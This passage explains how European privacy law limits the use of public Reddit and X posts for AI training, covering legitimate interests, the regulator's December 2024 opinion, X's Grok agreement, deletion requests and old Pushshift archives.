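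European privacy law goes further because a public post under a made-up name can still be personal data, which a company needs a legal basis to process. Many AI developers rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their purpose against the effect on the people concerned. Europe's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that this basis can sometimes justify AI training, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect. Stricter rules cover information about health, religion and sexuality, which many Reddit forums discuss in detail.

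Privacy rules can stop a platform from training AI on its own archive. In August 2024, X agreed not to train Grok on posts it had collected from European users over the previous three months, after Ireland's privacy regulator took the company to court. If a platform can't lawfully train on some of its users' posts, it will probably struggle to sell them as training data.

European users can also object to the use of their data and, in many cases, have it erased. Handling these requests raises the platform's costs, but it may also make the feed more valuable. A developer that trains on an old Pushshift file gets no deletion notices and could be breaking the law without knowing which posts are the problem.
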